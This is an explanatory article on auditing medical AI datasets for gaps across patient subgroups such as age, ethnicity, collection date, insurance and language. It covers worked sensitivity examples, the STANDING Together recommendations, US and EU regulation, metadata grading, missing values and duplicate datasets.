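# Checking clinical datasets for gaps in age, ethnicity, time and other patient groups beyond sex and gender

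## What a clinical dataset records about its patients, and how gaps in it become errors

A clinical dataset is patient information that a hospital, clinic or research team gathered during care or for a study. Developers of medical artificial intelligence (AI) use these datasets to build and test models, which are computer programs that take in a patient's data and return a prediction, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. A model learns from the patients in its dataset, so it can fail for patients whom the dataset omits, mislabels or represents only with old records. An audit looks for these gaps, ideally before the model reaches a clinic. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women can still have gaps in age, ethnicity, date of care, insurance or language, so these are checked as well as sex.

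### What is in a clinical dataset

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) built MIMIC-CXR, one of the most widely used collections of chest X-rays. They searched a Boston hospital's electronic health record for everyone who had a chest X-ray in its emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then gathered all the chest X-rays the hospital held for those people from the same years, along with the radiologist's report on each examination. The collection contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients. Random numbers replace the patients' names and link each image to its report and patient.

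To train a model on these records and images, a developer also needs labels, the answers that the model should learn to give, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In the large public X-ray collections, software usually produces the labels by scanning the radiologists' reports for mentions of disease, since labelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand would take too long.

The remaining part is metadata, the data that describe a dataset or its records, such as patient age, collection date or scanner type. CheXpert Plus, a collection of about 223,000 chest X-rays from 64,725 patients, has unusually full metadata, with up to 47 technical fields for each image (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). It also records eight facts about each patient: age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance type, body mass index, whether the patient has died, and whether the patient needs an interpreter. Each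 recorded patient characteristic is an attribute, and patients who share a value of one attribute, or of several, form a subgroup. Even a complete field needs careful reading. The insurance field in CheXpert Plus gives each patient's status as of February 2024, but the images came out in 2019, so a patient may have changed insurer in between.

### How a developer trains and tests a model

To train a model, developers give it an image, compare its output with the label, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over many thousands of images. They then test it on patients who were not in the training data. Developers should split the data by patient and not by image, because two X-rays of one person resemble each other and a model could score well by recognising the person.

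Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish internal validation, which uses patients from the same population as the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from a different place, period or setting. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later team tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019.

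Most models return a score, and the clinic picks a decision threshold above which it acts. Four measures then describe how well the model does:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.
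- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

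A model can show no significant difference in AUROC between two subgroups and still give one of them more false alarms. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals that record race. No model showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between race groups at either hospital. But when all patients shared a single threshold, the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. This happened because the models gave one group higher scores. An auditor who compared only AUROC would have found no performance gap (a difference in a measure between two subgroups) and missed the difference in false alarms, which send patients for unnecessary tests.

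### Four ways a dataset harms a subgroup

A dataset can hold too few examples of a subgroup. Training reduces the total error, and twenty patients among twenty thousand contribute so little to it that the model can learn a rule that fits the other patients but not them. Having too few examples also makes test results for the subgroup unreliable. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) analyzed more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find subgroups in which two models gave different predictions for the same patients. One small subgroup, defined by both age and cardiac diagnosis, had high estimated disagreement, but the estimate was too uncertain to class the group as a high priority.

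Unrepresentative sampling is a separate problem, and it can affect even a subgroup with thousands of members. The patients in a dataset are the people who came to a particular place for a particular reason. Everyone in MIMIC-CXR had an X-ray in one emergency department, so its older patients are probably sicker than those of a family practice, and a model trained on them may misjudge milder disease. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of regions with different referral policies for ultrasound, where patients in one region are scanned at a later stage and the same diagnosis looks different on their images. According to the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society*, patients who stay away from hospitals, miss appointments or withhold their data out of distrust drop out of the records altogether.

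Measurements or labels can also be less accurate for one subgroup than for another. Fingertip pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared five devices with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. When a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the model. A dataset built from such readings would have no blanks, but its values would be wrong more often for patients with darker skin.

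Labels go wrong in a similar way. Software that scans reports misreads negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia" and hedged phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion", according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Chambon and colleagues checked their labels against radiologists' using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a labeller finds more true cases and adds fewer false ones. The best labels reached 0.93 against radiologists who read the same reports, but none passed 0.44 against radiologists who looked at the images. Much of the error therefore arises between the image and the report, and better text software cannot correct it.

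These errors fall unevenly by age. For *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024), three radiologists labelled reports from two X-ray collections by hand and compared four software tools with their answers. Overall accuracy ran from 83% to 94%. Three of the four tools made the most errors in patients over 80, at an average error rate of 15.8%. (The fourth, GPT-4, did worst in patients aged 60 to 80.)

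The harm done by wrong labels depends partly on whether a model can identify the subgroup from the image. Jones and Glocker took eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with an attribute and deliberately labelled 25% of the diseased patients in one subgroup as healthy. When a model could not easily tell the subgroups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the mislabelled subgroup benefited from the rule the model learned from everyone else. Accuracy for the mislabelled subgroup fell when the model could tell them apart, since it could then learn a separate, worse rule for that subgroup. All the chest X-ray pairings were vulnerable to this loss of accuracy. A model can tell from a chest X-ray whether a patient is over 60 with an AUROC of about 0.92.

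Faulty labels distort both the model and the audit. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumours on MRI scans and scored its outlines from 0 to 1 for overlap with a reference outline. The gap in scores between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 when measured against experts' outlines, and the model did worst on patients aged 40 or under. Measured against outlines drawn by software, the same model's gap was 0.056. When the team trained a new model on the software's outlines, the true gap grew to 0.066. Even an accurate label can stand for the wrong thing, as when a developer uses past health-care costs as a substitute for medical need.

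The last of the four is temporal drift, a change in patients, care or recording that makes older data a worse guide to current patients. Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors adopt new treatments, and the patients differ from those of ten years before. Some models still perform well on later patients. ADNEX, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.91 in women recruited years after its development data ended. Privacy measures can make drift hard to check. To protect identities, Johnson and colleagues moved every patient's dates by a different amount into the years 2100 to 2200. This keeps each patient's X-rays in order, but the shifted dates no longer show the real year any of them was taken.

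### What a head count can reveal

The simplest audit counts the patients in each subgroup, which directly shows where examples are short. The counts reveal unrepresentative sampling only if the auditor compares them with figures for the reference population (the patients the dataset should represent), and only for attributes included in the metadata. They cannot reveal inaccurate measurements or labels. Counting by year shows how old the data are, but not whether care has changed since. In the breast MRI experiment, each of the three age groups had exactly 349 patients, so a count would have found no problem, but there was still an age gap.

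A shortage may also do little harm. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one subgroup's share of the data in a second round of training from none to all, while holding the total fixed. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR did equally well on older patients whether or not that round included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the round included none of them. The first round had trained every model on a random sample of the whole dataset, so the X-ray model had probably met older patients before.

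Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took every image of dark skin out of the training data for a skin-disease model but kept such images in the test data. The gap in sensitivity between light and dark skin went from 9 percentage points to 11, which is within the variation between training runs. When they instead kept the training images but marked 20% of the dark-skinned patients who had a condition as healthy, the gap rose to 16 points. Marking all of them as healthy raised it to 28. No real hospital mislabels every case, but 20% is plausible given the error rates above. On this evidence, label quality deserves at least as much of an auditor's time as subgroup size. Counting patients is still necessary, because the error rate is unknown in a subgroup too small to test.

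### How an average hides a failure

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one city hospital has assembled a dataset of 20,000 adults who had a chest X-ray there between 2012 and 2018. The metadata give age, sex and race, with race in a single field of broad categories. Of these patients, 1,000 have the condition that a model should detect. The developer divides the patients into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every patient has a prediction from a model that did not train on them. The results for the 1,000 cases are these:

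| Age of patient | Cases | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 85 | 985 | 887 | 98 | 90.1% |
| 85 or over | 15 | 8 | 7 | 53.3% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |

The model detects only slightly more than half of the cases in patients aged 85 or over, but a developer who reports only the bottom row would give an overall sensitivity of 89.5%, which looks respectable. That figure barely reflects the gap because it weights each subgroup by its number of cases, and patients aged 85 or over account for 1.5% of cases. If the model had missed all 15 of their cases, overall sensitivity would still have been 88.7%.

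The 53% is uncertain because it is based on only fifteen cases. A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson score interval, which the subgroup-analysis software *meval* (2025) uses for sensitivity, runs from about 30% to 75% for the oldest patients and from 88% to 92% for the rest. The ranges do not overlap, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance if the auditor had planned to look at this age group. The evidence would be weaker if the auditor had checked fifty subgroups and picked the worst, since some subgroup always scores lowest. The size of the gap is still uncertain, since the model might find only three in ten of the oldest patients with the condition, or as many as three in four.

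The table also doesn't show the cause. The hospital may have had too few very old patients to learn from, or mostly very ill ones. Or its labelling software may have made more mistakes on their reports, in which case the true number of cases was not 15. These causes need different remedies, so collecting data from more patients would not fix bad labels.

The auditor therefore starts by choosing which patient groups to check, reading the metadata, counting what is missing, and comparing the dataset with its reference population. The auditor then checks more closely for gaps in age, race, ethnicity, skin tone, collection dates, income, insurance, language, place, and combinations of these. After that, the auditor looks for groups that a model fails on but no metadata field records, and finally decides what to do about each gap.

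## Choosing which patient groups to check

An audit can find gaps only in the attributes that someone chose to examine. In the chest X-ray example, a developer who compared only men with women would not have seen the failure in patients aged 85 or over. The auditor therefore lists the attributes to check, with a written reason for each, before looking at any results.

### Working from the intended use

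It is tempting to open the dataset and check whichever columns it has. That approach leaves out any attribute that the people who built the dataset never thought to record. A better list starts from the tool's intended use: the patients, the place, the data the tool takes in, and what the clinic does with the result. An X-ray model that screens people in a mobile van will meet patients with no regular doctor, while the same model in an emergency department will meet patients too frail to stand. For each attribute that might matter in that setting, the auditor asks four questions:

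- Could it change the disease, either how common it is or how it looks? Tuberculosis is far more common in some countries than in others, so country of birth matters for a model that looks for it.
- Could it change the measurement? A patient who cannot stand has the X-ray lying down, and fluid around the lungs then spreads along the back and is harder to see.
- Could it change the label? Most of the labelling tools described earlier made more errors on reports about patients over 80.
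- Could it change who gets care, and when? Uninsured patients may put off a visit until they are very ill, so a hospital may hold few records of their early disease.

An attribute goes on the list if the answer to any of these questions is yes. No auditor can answer them all alone, so Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, recommend drawing on published studies, experts in the tool's intended use, patients with relevant experience, and tests of the data and the model. They also warn that a link between race and a disease often has a cause other than race itself. Some links are biological, as with the sickle cell gene, which is especially common in Black people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa, but many others come from poverty and discrimination. An auditor who suspects poverty should list income or insurance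 as well as race, because each racial group includes both rich and poor patients.

The auditor then adds the groups that the law names, even if all four answers are no, since a regulator may ask about them.

An auditor can compare results by an attribute such as ethnicity whether or not the model receives it as an input. *Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) argues for reconsidering the relevant attributes for each application, because in medicine some of them bear directly on diagnosis, and leaving those out of a model can cause bias.

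### The STANDING Together recommendations

The advice from Alderman and colleagues is part of the STANDING Together recommendations (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The core of the work was a Delphi study, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds.

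The team began with 30 draft items taken from a review of existing standards and a survey. In autumn 2022, 194 people voted on the drafts, and 106 voted on the revised versions. A public consultation then produced one more item, on which 71 people voted in spring 2023. That June, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days to debate and reword the items. They kept the 29 of 32 items that won at least 70% of the vote. Eighteen are for the curators who build datasets and 11 are for the people who use them.

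The recommendations are the agreed opinion of a large panel, and the study did not test whether datasets that follow them yield safer models. The online voting was also lenient, since an item would be dropped only if 75% of voters opposed it. No item met that threshold, so all the removals happened at the meeting. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired voters may have accepted items without much thought, and that working online and in English excluded some people.

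The programme was originally funded to work on race and ethnicity. While defining its scope, the team concluded that the attributes that matter depend on the place and the purpose, so it decided against a fixed list. Caste, for example, affects people's health in some countries and has no meaning in others. The team's examples of attributes are sex, gender, race, ethnicity, age, socioeconomic status, sexual orientation, disability, pregnancy, marital status, religion or belief, nationality, ancestry, occupation, language, caste, creed and tribe.

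Three of the items for curators deal with groups. Under item 1.2a, curators should summarise the groups in the dataset, explain why they chose those groups and categories, and say which groups they know are missing and why. A missing group can be harmless, as when a collection of children's X-rays contains no adults. It is more worrying when people with impaired mobility are missing from trial data because they could not get to the trial's screening appointment.

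Under item 1.2b, curators should state whether the dataset gives each attribute for individual patients or only as totals, whether anyone merged or derived categories, and what proportion of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Wherever possible, patients should report their own attributes, and curators should supply the original answers along with any recoded ones.

Under item 1.2c, curators should include the relevant attributes when they have them, explain why any are missing, and identify groups at risk of worse health for social reasons. Very young or old people, people with severe disabilities, and refugees are at risk almost everywhere, while a marginalised religious group or caste may be at risk only in the place where the data were collected.

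The items for users also set the order of work. Before testing, users name the groups that this particular tool might harm, which the recommendations call "contextualised groups of interest", and report whether the data represent them. After testing those groups, they search the remaining groups for unexpected failures.

### Why collection date belongs on the list

Lists that start from discrimination law leave out collection date because it describes a record, not a person. It belongs on an audit list because of temporal drift, and because it is a proxy for facts that metadata often omit, such as the scanner or coding rules in use. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international guideline, recommends collecting attributes of the data, including the centre, the machine and the image annotation method, as well as attributes of the patients.

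Under item 1.1f of STANDING Together, curators of a dataset that follows patients over time or has several versions should describe any known or expected change in the population, medical practice or data collection, including devices and software. These changes can be gradual, such as lengthening life expectancy, or sudden, such as the fall in deaths from an infection after a vaccine arrives.

Date also differs from the other attributes because the subgroup that matters most, future patients, is always missing from the dataset. Clinicians always use a tool after its developers have collected the data. The best available substitute is the most recent part of the dataset, so an auditor can divide the records into periods, as with age bands, and check the model's performance on the latest one.

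The answers for other attributes can also change over time. A community that was small when a hospital collected its data may since have grown, and a model may get worse for one subgroup faster than for another. This change in the performance gap between subgroups over time is called fairness drift. Alderman and colleagues advise repeating the evaluation because the groups at risk may change.

### Which attributes studies check

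Research on fairness in medical AI has concentrated on a few attributes. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 studies found by searching five databases up to September 2024. Race or ethnicity appeared in 55.9% of them, sex or gender in 51.6%, and age in 30.2%. The next most common were socioeconomic status, skin tone, location, health condition, language, institution and education, in that order. "Time dynamics", marital status and clinicians' experience were among the rarer attributes, and religion and sexual orientation appeared once each.

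The figure for age is surprisingly low, given that most hospitals record age and there is good evidence that errors vary with it. This may be partly because researchers choose attributes to suit the data they already have. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets. Studies using a well-known public heart disease dataset covered only age and sex, while those using MIMIC, a family of hospital databases with fuller records, also covered language, education and marital status. Liu and colleagues also found many technical papers in which researchers picked a dataset and some attributes to demonstrate a method, without clearly justifying how they handled those attributes. Few studies looked at combinations of attributes.

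These percentages probably overstate how often developers in general check these attributes, because the review counted only studies about fairness and so left out developers who checked none. The review also covered only papers in English.

The way fairness is defined may help explain why studies so rarely check for gaps over time. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of literature from 2014 to 2024, defines a fairness metric as a measure of discrimination against people or groups defined by a "sensitive attribute". Under that definition, a model that works on records from 2012 but fails on those from 2018 would not count as unfair, although its current patients would be worse off. Because so few studies have looked at the rarer attributes, an auditor can't treat the lack of reported gaps as evidence that there are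 none.

### Groups the law names

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, from an AI model to a paper flowchart, that supports clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

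The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which is a problem for medical imaging. A chest X-ray model may receive only the image but be able to infer the patient's age from it, as described earlier. The general ban still covers such a model, but a hospital that searched only for tools with an age or race field would miss it. Income and insurance are not on the list.

A separate change in 2026 may have weakened the ban. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on Title VI, the 1964 law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning greater harm to one group regardless of intent, as a test of discrimination. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and most harm from dataset gaps is unintended,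 so hospitals may now face less legal pressure over unintended racial gaps.

A second set of US rules applies to companies that sell electronic health record software. Since January 2025, they have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that their federally certified products supply. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The 2023 rule behind it, HTI-1, required a description of how well the training data represented patients by race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status, a longer list than the one under Section 1557.

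The requirement for AI disclosures ends on December 28 under HTI-5, a rule that ONC, the federal office for health information technology, finalised in October 2026. ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026), which likened the disclosures to a nutrition label. The final rule cut only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removed the AI disclosures.

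Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance was costly, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Many tools inside health records also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's device review, so the nondiscrimination rule is their only federal check. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. The items about the patients in the training data are the most useful for an audit.

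Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI, a class that includes much diagnostic software. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, summarise it as requiring data that are as representative, error-free and complete as possible. The data must represent the people and setting the system is intended for, and developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The article does not list the attributes to check, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including age, disability, language, religion, ethnic and social origin, and property.

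None of this binds developers yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### A short list or a long one

One reason to use a short, fixed list of patient groups is that hospitals can compare audits only if they use the same categories. Tsalidis and colleagues describe a project that pools the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospitals. Every site used the two standard US ethnicity categories, but some also offered more than 100 subcategories. The subcategories may be valuable within one hospital, but the project can compare sites only on the categories they share.

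A short list of subgroups also gives more reliable results. In the chest X-ray example, one patient in twenty has the condition. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 35 cases, and therefore a subgroup of about 700 patients. To be 95% confident that the estimates for 50 subgroups are all that close, the auditor needs nearly 100 cases in each subgroup, or about 2,000 patients. Without such an adjustment, false alarms become more likely as the list grows. On a model with no gaps, fifty independent tests at the usual 5% level would show at least one apparent gap 92% of the time, compared with 19% for four tests.

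Combining attributes can produce more groups than there are patients. If each of the 18 example attributes in STANDING Together had only two values, they would define 262,144 combinations, about thirteen times the number of patients in the example dataset.

Recording and sharing more patient attributes also increases the risk to privacy. Few people in a city are 87, speak a particular minority language and had an X-ray in a given month, so those three facts may identify a patient. Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. They suggest publishing totals instead of individual values when the risk is high. An auditor can use totals to compare the dataset with the reference population, but not to check whether the model fails for a subgroup, which requires linking each patient's attributes to the model's prediction.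 A hospital can run that check itself and release only the results.

The argument for checking a long list of attributes is that the groups harmed often depend on the local setting. A standard American list would not include caste, and a list based on discrimination law would leave out collection date and the scanner used. A fixed list also tends to repeat the narrow focus of earlier research, which has examined few attributes beyond race, sex and age.

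A reasonable compromise is for every audit to report a fixed core of attributes in standard categories: age, race and ethnicity, collection period, and sex for comparison. Before testing, the auditor adds a few more that the four questions justify for the particular tool. The auditor can also explore any other attribute in the dataset, but must use new patients to confirm any gap that appears. This keeps the number of formal tests small while still letting the auditor find unexpected gaps.

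### The list for the chest X-ray model

Suppose that the hospital in the example is in the United States. From 2027 it plans to run the model on every adult who has a chest X-ray there and to move likely cases up the radiologists' queue. A patient whose case the model misses will wait longer for a diagnosis. The auditor's list might look like this:

| Attribute | Reason to check it | What the dataset holds | Part of the list |
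|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Disease and labelling errors both vary with age | Age of each patient | Core |
| Race and ethnicity | Federal law names race and national origin; access to care may differ | One field with broad categories | Core |
| Collection year | Use will start nine years after the newest image | Only the overall range, 2012 to 2018 | Core |
| Sex | Comparison with other audits | Sex of each patient | Core |
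| Position during the X-ray | Frail and disabled patients often have it lying down | Nothing | Addition |
| Language | Staff may record less history for a patient who needs an interpreter | Nothing | Addition |
| Insurance | Uninsured patients may arrive at a later stage of illness | Nothing | Addition |

The auditor must also fix the age bands in advance. A single band for everyone aged 65 or over would combine the oldest patients with many younger ones and could hide the failure. Patients aged 85 or over get their own band because there was good reason to expect problems in that group. Their 15 cases are well short of 35, but that figure is a guide to precision, not a minimum for checking a group.

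The auditor leaves marital status and religion off the main list because the answer to all four questions was no for both. Pregnancy could matter, but the auditor also leaves it off because doctors avoid X-raying pregnant patients when they can, so the dataset will include too few of them for a test. The auditor records that nobody has tested the model on pregnant patients.

The dataset has no fields for position, language or insurance. The auditor keeps them on the list, marked as unchecked, because dropping them would limit the list to what the dataset already records. Meanwhile, the auditor asks whether the hospital can supply them from the original image files, interpreter bookings and billing records.

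## Reading the metadata and counting what is missing

The dataset in the chest X-ray example has no field for three of the seven attributes on the auditor's list. Before testing the model, the auditor has to check the fields for the other four, which may be half empty or full of unusable values.

### Listing the fields and grading each attribute

The auditor starts by listing every metadata field, with its codes, units and the values that appear in it. A data dictionary, which defines the fields, helps, but it may be out of date, so the auditor should compare it with the files. Some fields are stored outside the main table. Image files, for example, usually have a header that can include the scanner, the date and the patient's position.

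Useful documentation may also be published separately from the dataset. The CheXpert team released its dataset, which CheXpert Plus extends, without a datasheet, a standard description of where data came from and how it was collected. Some of the team later co-wrote one, but Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) point out in *In the Picture* that the original dataset does not link to it. An auditor should therefore look for later papers about a dataset as well as the original.

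The next step is to grade how well the dataset documents each attribute. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, did this for patients' ages in 180 public datasets. Their five grades work for any attribute:

- Per patient: the files give a value for each person, such as an age of 87. The auditor can count any subgroup and link each patient to the model's prediction.
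- In bands: the files put each person in a range, such as 80 to 89. The auditor can test only the groups that the bands allow, and cannot split "65 and over" at 85.
- As a summary: a paper gives a total or an average, such as a mean age of 58, so the auditor cannot test the model on any age group.
- In prose: a description such as "adult patients" rules some groups out and gives no numbers.
- Not at all.

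In the chest X-ray dataset, age, sex and race get the top grade. Collection year is graded as summary information only, and the three attributes without a field get the bottom grade. The grades do not reflect how broad the categories are. The hospital gives race for individual patients, but in categories so broad that they may hide the group of interest.

*VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical imaging datasets in which an assessor instead checks 22 features, such as who labelled the images and when. A feature gets a full point if software can read it, half a point if it appears only in unstructured form, such as in a companion paper, and nothing if it is absent. This suits someone who wants to merge many datasets automatically. A grade for each attribute is more useful than a total score for auditing patient groups, because a dataset could score well overall and still omit patients'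 ages.

### Measuring completeness

For a per-patient attribute, completeness is the fraction of patients with a usable value. The auditor counts patients rather than images, because otherwise someone with ten X-rays would count ten times.

Some values look usable but are not. An age of 999, a birth date of 1 January 1900, or an age of 0 in a dataset of adults was probably entered to fill a required field. Every X-ray in MIMIC-CXR has a date, but the curators shifted the dates, so completeness for the calendar year is zero. Wrong values also count as present when completeness is measured, which matters most for race.

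The auditor then repeats the calculation within subgroups. They cannot directly calculate how complete the race field is for each race, because the race of patients with a blank field is unknown. But they can calculate it by age band, sex, ward and year, by whether patients have the condition, and by whether the model was right about them. A large difference between groups suggests that the blanks are not random.

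Tests that combine attributes can only use patients with every value recorded, and the number of these patients falls quickly as attributes are added. If five fields are each 90% complete and the blanks are independent, only 59% of patients have all five.

### Finding out why a value is missing

How an auditor should handle an empty field depends on why it is empty. If the hospital never asked patients which language they speak, the auditor has no data to request and needs a substitute, such as interpreter bookings. If the hospital has the values but removed them from the dataset to protect privacy, it may agree to run the test itself. If the patient declined to answer or staff wrote "unknown", a better registration process would help only with future patients. "Other" is an answer, so the auditor counts it separately from the blanks.

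Published files rarely show which of these happened. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets*, searched each dataset's documentation, website and papers for patients' demographics. They marked what they could not find as "not reported", and warned that the organisation might still hold it privately. An auditor can often find out by asking the curators whether they collected the attribute. The auditor then records "not collected", "withheld", "declined" and "unknown" as separate codes, and uses "not reported" only when the curators do not reply.

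### Why the unknown records have to stay

Deleting patients whose race is unknown can hide a model's errors. In an invented example, a hospital recorded race for 18,000 of its 20,000 patients, so the field is 90% complete. There are only two racial groups, A and B, and staff failed to record race for 5% of group A and 30% of group B. Clerks ask about race at the front desk, which patients who come by ambulance never reach, and a larger share of group B comes by ambulance. Patients who come by ambulance are also more likely to be X-rayed lying down, so the model misses more of their disease.

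| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, everyone | 16,000 (80.0%) | 4,000 (20.0%) |
| Patients, without the unknowns | 15,200 (84.4%) | 2,800 (15.6%) |
| Cases found, everyone | 726 of 800 (90.8%) | 169 of 200 (84.5%) |
| Cases found, without the unknowns | 696 of 760 (91.6%) | 126 of 140 (90.0%) |

After deleting the unknowns, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the hospital had left out a fifth of group B, and would see a performance gap of less than 2 percentage points instead of about 6. Deleting them would have given the right patient shares if staff had failed to record race for the same proportion of each group, and the right sensitivities if, within each group, the model did equally well on patients with and without a recorded race.

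In practice the auditor cannot see the rows for everyone, but can treat patients whose group is unknown as a subgroup. The model found 73 of the 100 cases among them and 822 of the 900 (91.3%) among other patients, so something is wrong for the unknown subgroup, even though the auditor cannot tell who is in it.

The auditor can also work out the lowest and highest possible sensitivity for group B. If all 27 missed cases of unknown race belonged to group B and all 73 found ones to group A, sensitivity for group B would be 126 of 167, or 75%. If the missed cases all belonged to group A and the found ones to group B, it would be 199 of 213, or 93%. The range of 75% to 93% describes the data more fairly than the 90% in the last row.

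### Tracing reused data to its source

Many public datasets contain images from older ones, and information gets lost in the copying. Erdman and colleagues found that 16 of their 180 datasets repackaged data that others had already released. In eight of them, the new version left out patients' ages that the original had included. An auditor who read only the copy would grade the reporting of age as "not at all", although the source has the ages.

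Copying data can also make a model useless. Several teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on X-rays of infected adults and uninfected children, according to AuntMinnie's *'Frankenstein' datasets, other flaws hamper COVID-19 AI studies*. The researcher Roberts said in a University of Cambridge statement that such a model would be useful only for telling children from adults. A 2024 systematic review of 192 datasets used in COVID-19 research found that some included unacknowledged old X-rays of children. Comparing ages across diagnoses would have exposed the problem, but most of those datasets did not give ages.

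Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, measured how common reuse is by looking for duplicates among about 565,000 three-dimensional scans in 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a 16 × 16 × 16 grid and recorded whether each cell was above or below the scan's median brightness, which gives a fingerprint of 4,096 ones and zeros. They counted two scans as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in 100 places or fewer. With some extra processing and manual tracing, they found 118,487 duplicate pairs. When they counted the 782 datasets from the OpenNeuro repository as one, 136 of the resulting 253 datasets overlapped at least partly with others. Deleting the surplus copies reduced the number of scans by 7.2%.

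The team then checked 5,000 pairs by eye. Of 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of one scan. These 4,000 were each scan's closest match, so the rate would be far lower among random pairs. The method can also fail if someone has rotated, flipped or cropped the image. A match is therefore good evidence of reuse, but finding no match does not show that two datasets are independent.

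Duplicates distort an audit by making a subgroup look larger than it is. If two merged sources contain the same 40 patients aged 85 or over, a simple count gives 80. Copies that fall in both the training and the test data also inflate the model's scores. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, found pairs of skin datasets so alike that a team could train on one, test on the other, and wrongly believe it had validated the model externally.

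To trace a dataset, the auditor follows each part back to a hospital and a range of dates, which may take several steps. For example, a set of liver scans called LiTS is in both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both. Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that curators publish a short machine-readable file, called MAP, that lists the source datasets, how much of each they used, what they changed and how they handled duplicates. Without such a file, the auditor has to make the list by hand.

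### What audits of datasets and studies have found

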